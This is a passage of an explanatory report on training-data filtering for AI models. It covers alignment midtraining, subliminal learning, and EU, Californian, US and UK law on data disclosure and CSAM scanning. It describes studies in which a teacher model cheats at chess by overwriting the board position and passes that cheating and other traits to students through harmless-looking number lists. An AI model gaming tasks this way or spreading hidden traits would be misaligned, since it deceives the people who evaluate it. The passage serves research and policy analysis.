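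The researchers then trained all the models to be safe and helpful assistants. The model previously trained on text about good AI still did best, choosing the bad action 9% of the time when told to behave well, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model given extra stories about bad AI now did better than the unfiltered one.

These effects may not last in a more capable model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, which was then trained in mathematics and programming. The documents about good AI still helped a little on the original questions. In tests of conversation, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly scored about the same, and at least as well as a model trained on neither. In more realistic tasks, the three did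 not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make failures more salient to the model, so that it later learns good conduct faster, but has not tested this.

A small amount of fine-tuning can also reverse what a model learned from such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

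The second model could still reproduce the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit. But its conduct had changed, so a developer who only questioned it about its rules would have missed the problem.

### How a trait can pass through harmless-looking data

So far, the filters have at least had something to find. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment, which Alex Cloud and colleagues devised:

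1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except such numbers and the marks between them.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often chooses cats.

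Checking the lists one by one can't prevent this, because each one looks normal on its own. Suppose the instruction about cats raises the teacher's use of the digit 7 from 10% to 11%. A list of 30 digits would then contain an average of 3.3 sevens instead of 3, which nobody could notice. But 10,000 lists would contain about 33,000 sevens instead of 30,000, a difference far too large to be chance. The student trains on all the lists, so it can learn the pattern. Because it started with the same weights as the teacher, the changes that make it write more sevens can also make it more likely to mention cats.

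A developer could look for such patterns in the dataset as a whole. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) mentions one method, which averages the internal activity a dataset produces in a model. A record of which model wrote the data would also help, since the trait usually passes only between related models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

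Dubiński and colleagues showed that more serious traits can also pass from a teacher model to its students. They made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the board position, and had it generate 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat.

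The chess students learned from the numbers and from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens. AI-written text copied from the web doesn't include those probabilities. But ordinary text was enough to pass on a skill. One student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The teacher was good at counting letters.

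Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to fine-tune that needs less computation, but disappeared when they adjusted the whole model. Dubiński and colleagues also trained only added weights, so their results don't contradict this. The effect usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those used in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the original instructions and 12.9% without them. The danger therefore looks greater for fine-tuning on another model's output than for pre-training on the web.

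Judging items separately can also fail in more ordinary ways. In one experiment from *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a student model wrote answers and learned from a badly behaved teacher's reactions to them. An AI judge first deleted the bad answers, about 15% to 20% of the total, but this made no difference. One student misbehaved in 39.6% of tests with the judge and 39.3% without it.

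Whether text is harmful also depends on its context. A frank summary of a patient's records is appropriate between two doctors but not in a reply to a stranger. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on data that is acceptable in its original context can lead it to give unsafe answers, including ones that violate privacy.

Developers can instead filter data by its likely effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts how fine-tuning on a dataset would change a model and uses the predictions to remove items. In one test on GPT-4.1, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 after fine-tuning on data filtered this way, a smaller increase than with the alternatives, which included an ordinary classifier and no filter.

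### Whether models need bad examples to behave well

One possible explanation for much of this evidence, and for the better results in biology, is that filtering can keep a model from learning a fact, but a model needs examples of bad conduct to recognise such conduct and refuse to take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a contrast between knowledge and behaviour that fits this explanation, but it reviews other people's research, so it is not a separate test.

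The explanation combines two claims, one better supported than the other. The first is that a model can behave badly without having read much bad conduct. The model trained only on Maini and colleagues' safest pages still complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues' model was fairly toxic when trained without any text from 4chan. Neither dataset was perfectly clean, but we should also expect such behavior because insults consist of ordinary words and complying with a harmful request is much like complying with any other.

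The second claim, that a model *needs* bad examples to learn to refuse, has weaker support. Li and colleagues' results support it, since models that had read more toxic text were better at detecting it. But Tice and colleagues improved their model's conduct by removing text about AI, and Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better after filtering had removed most of their medical knowledge. Apparently, a model can know very little about a subject and still recognise it well enough to decline questions about it. Bad examples may therefore help without being necessary, and may help more with subtle things such as hostility than with a subject that has its own vocabulary.

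A fair test would be to train one model on safe pages and another on the same pages plus harmful ones, giving both the same refusals throughout pre-training. Unlike those of Maini and colleagues, the refusals must be written without drawing on harmful pages. If the model trained only on safe pages resisted misuse just as well after harmless fine-tuning, the second claim would be wrong. The claim would also be doubtful if a few thousand labelled examples in fine-tuning helped as much as billions of tokens of toxic text in pre-training, or if the advantage of toxic text disappeared in larger models. The models that Li, Maini and their colleagues trained had fewer than 2 billion weights, while Beam has 501 billion.

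The claim about knowledge could also be wrong. A student model learned letter counting from unrelated text, so training on a related model's output might restore a skill that a developer had filtered out, although these experiments did not test this with dangerous biology. A large enough model might also work out the missing facts from the science left in its training data. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, but they tested only small models.

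## Laws on what developers must disclose, check and may hold

Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to filter out insults, virology or stories about dishonest AI. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have instead required them to publish an outline of where their data came from. The law is stricter on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Holding it is a crime, which also makes it hard to build and test filters that would remove it.

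### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs published in 2026 follow a form issued with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A company gives the size of its data in broad ranges and describes each kind of source, such as public datasets, licensed collections, web pages, users' data and synthetic data. For web pages, it lists the top tenth of domains by the amount of content they supplied, though smaller companies can list fewer.

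The form doesn't cover individual items. Every collection of more than 1 billion images falls in the same band, so LAION-5B would look the same size as a collection ten times larger. A list of domains can reveal that a developer copied a photo-sharing site, but not which photographs it took. David Thiel's team searched for abuse images using LAION-5B's list of links, which nobody could do with an EU summary.

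The form has one short field on filtering, in which the developer describes in general terms how it avoided or removed illegal content. The developer can leave out trade secrets and doesn't have to report how much it removed or what its filter missed. The field doesn't cover the filtering of legal material, such as most graphic violence and nearly all virology. The European Commission describes the form as a "common minimal baseline", which seems accurate.

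Regulators can learn more than the public. Developers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's transparency chapter has them record how they cleaned their data and what they did, if anything, to detect unsuitable sources, including sources of CSAM. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request this record, but developers don't have to publish it. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, gives filtering of training data as one example of a safety measure, and developers can choose others instead.

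The rules have taken effect in stages. The dates in the table come from the Spanish government's open-data site datos.gob.es (2025), Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | New general-purpose models need a public summary |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can inspect models, restrict access to the market and fine developers |
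| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 also need a summary |

A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could use such requests to get the error rates that the public summaries leave out.

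### The EU's ban on systems that generate abuse images

The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it covers not only purpose-built "nudifier" apps but also any general system from which people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images, if the developer has no "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million.

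A developer's compliance depends on what its system can produce and how well it is protected, and only indirectly on the training data. A company that trained on unfiltered data could probably comply if it had strong checks on prompts and outputs. Careful filtering could still leave a developer in breach, because a model may combine adult nudity with ordinary pictures of children. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, still lists training-data filtering among the safeguards that makers of image, video and audio generators should prioritise. This is especially good advice for open-weight models, whose users can remove the output checks. Regulators have not yet shown which safeguards they will accept as reasonable.

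### California's training data law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets covering at least twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources of the datasets, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The topic closest to filtering is whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. A company could answer that in one sentence without mentioning CSAM, violence or an error rate.

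CAIDP's guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply with the law. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. xAI also claims that forcing it to publish violates its freedom of speech.

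On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional, according to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed, and in May it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). A central question on appeal is how strictly courts should examine laws that make companies disclose facts. Lawfare points out that the answer could affect other AI transparency laws.

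The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that the public needs more information about systems that increasingly shape what people read and see online. That is a good argument for disclosure in general, but AB 2013 gives the public little of the information needed to judge a filter. The trade secret argument looks weaker for filters than for sources, because a competitor might profit from learning which archive a company licensed but would gain very little from learning that the company's violence filter has a recall of 90%.

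### Why searching for abuse images is legally risky

A developer needs confirmed abuse images to train and test a CSAM classifier, and someone has to look at what the classifier flags. An ordinary company can commit a crime by doing any of these things. To avoid this, Thiel relied on a Canadian charity, OpenAI on NCMEC, and Creţu and colleagues on a harmless substitute. Most developers can't easily arrange such help, and results from a substitute may not hold for real abuse images.

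The law can also discourage developers from scanning their data for CSAM. A developer who copies billions of web images probably holds some CSAM without knowing it. In the United States, the crime of possession requires knowledge, which a scan provides. Not scanning is also risky, since US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a nervous company may still decide that scanning is the greater legal risk.

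Federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, and a large service can be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report. But the statute expressly does not require services to search for CSAM, so Amazon had no federal duty to run the scan that led to its hundreds of thousands of reports. The statute is also written for communication and storage services, so it may not cover a company that only trains models.

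### The proposed American safe harbour

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to search their training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Within a year of the bill's passage, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting this material. The bill would also create a safe harbour, under which courts would have to dismiss lawsuits over a search that followed the framework, unless the developer had acted with gross negligence, recklessness or worse.

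The case for the bill is that companies are more likely to search if a search can't be used against them. Senator John Cornyn says in a press release, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), that technology companies are "often unwittingly" giving offenders the tools to make such material. A shared framework could also specify what companies should put in a report, which might have prevented much of the confusion over Amazon's.

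However, if a developer followed the framework but its scan missed a victim's picture, the developer might argue that the law blocked her claim. The exception for gross negligence would help her only if the scan had been very poor. A voluntary framework would also leave developers free not to search.

The bill may give developers only limited protection. It bars any "cause of action", which normally means a lawsuit, but doesn't change the crime of possession, so a company could still fear prosecution. It covers only data gathered by crawling or scraping, not stock libraries or users' uploads. It also doesn't mention generating abuse images to test a finished model.

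The Senate referred the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill tracker Legilist's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action as of June 2026. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has gone further on testing, but for finished models rather than training data. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies that test whether a model can produce CSAM are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk", so they can't verify that their safeguards work. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers must write regulations, and Parliament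 must approve them, before anyone can be authorised.

The defence can cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. It can also apply to text such as advice on grooming, which *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) gives as an example of what testers might look for. Ministers can attach conditions, make breaching them punishable by a fine, and charge fees.

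The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to do so. An authorised developer could therefore train one image generator on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then measure how often each produced abuse imagery, provided it could legally obtain and hold the training data. Keeping abuse images to build a better filter would be much harder to fit within that definition.

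Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. The argument is strong, because careless developers are the least likely to volunteer. But if every developer had to run its own tests, many more companies would generate and store abuse images. The government plans to authorise only a small number of organisations to test models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. Requiring developers to submit their models to one of those organisations would avoid most of the conflict, if the testers could handle the work.

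Even if testing before release were mandatory, people could still fine-tune an open-weight model on abuse images afterwards. The same Act creates a separate offence of adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence will not criminalise developers whose models others misuse. In July 2026, *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

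### The Safety by Design commitments

In some respects companies have promised more than any of these laws require. In April 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced Safety by Design commitments from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to choose their training data carefully, remove CSAM from it and report confirmed cases. They also agreed to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. This last promise covers legal images that hash matching would not flag.

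The companies also promised to publish their progress. Thorn's early progress reports covered two smaller companies, Civitai and Metaphysic. They listed what each had done and what remained, but relied on the companies' own accounts. The five large developers that answered Bloomberg's questions in January 2026 seem to be keeping the promise to search their data, but outsiders can't tell how well they do it.

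Thorn and AISI have since written a more detailed protocol for developers and the sites that host models. It describes reliably detecting CSAM in training data as an unsolved technical problem. Developers therefore couldn't yet comply with a law that ordered them to remove all CSAM, but lawmakers could reasonably require them to scan their data for known images and publish an error rate.

### Disclosing sources, screening content and protecting reviewers

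A law can require developers to disclose their sources, screen what they collect, or protect the people who review it. A developer can do any one of these without the others, so the table compares the rules on each separately.

| Rule | Disclose sources | Screen training data | Protect reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Required, in outline | Not required; the developer describes any measures against illegal content | No |
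| EU ban on systems that generate CSAM | No | Not required, but can count as a safeguard | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Required, in outline | Not required; the developer states whether it cleaned the data | No |
| US duty to report CSAM | No | Not required | No |
| PROACTIV bill (not passed) | No | Voluntary | No |
| UK testing power | No | No | Possible, for authorised testers only |

Only the duty to disclose sources is firmly in force. The EU's ban puts some pressure on developers to screen their data, but they can use other safeguards instead. These rules give reviewers almost no protection. AISI says the conditions for authorised testing in the UK will protect researchers' wellbeing, but that will help a few specialists and not the much larger number of people who label data for contractors. Those workers have to rely on general employment law, as the former Facebook moderators in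 Kenya are doing.

Neither disclosure law requires a developer to say who labelled or reviewed its data. A few more lines on the EU's form would be enough to list the developer's contractors, the hours that people spent on graphic material and the care they received. Labellers could then find out which company they were working for, though this would not guarantee anyone better conditions.
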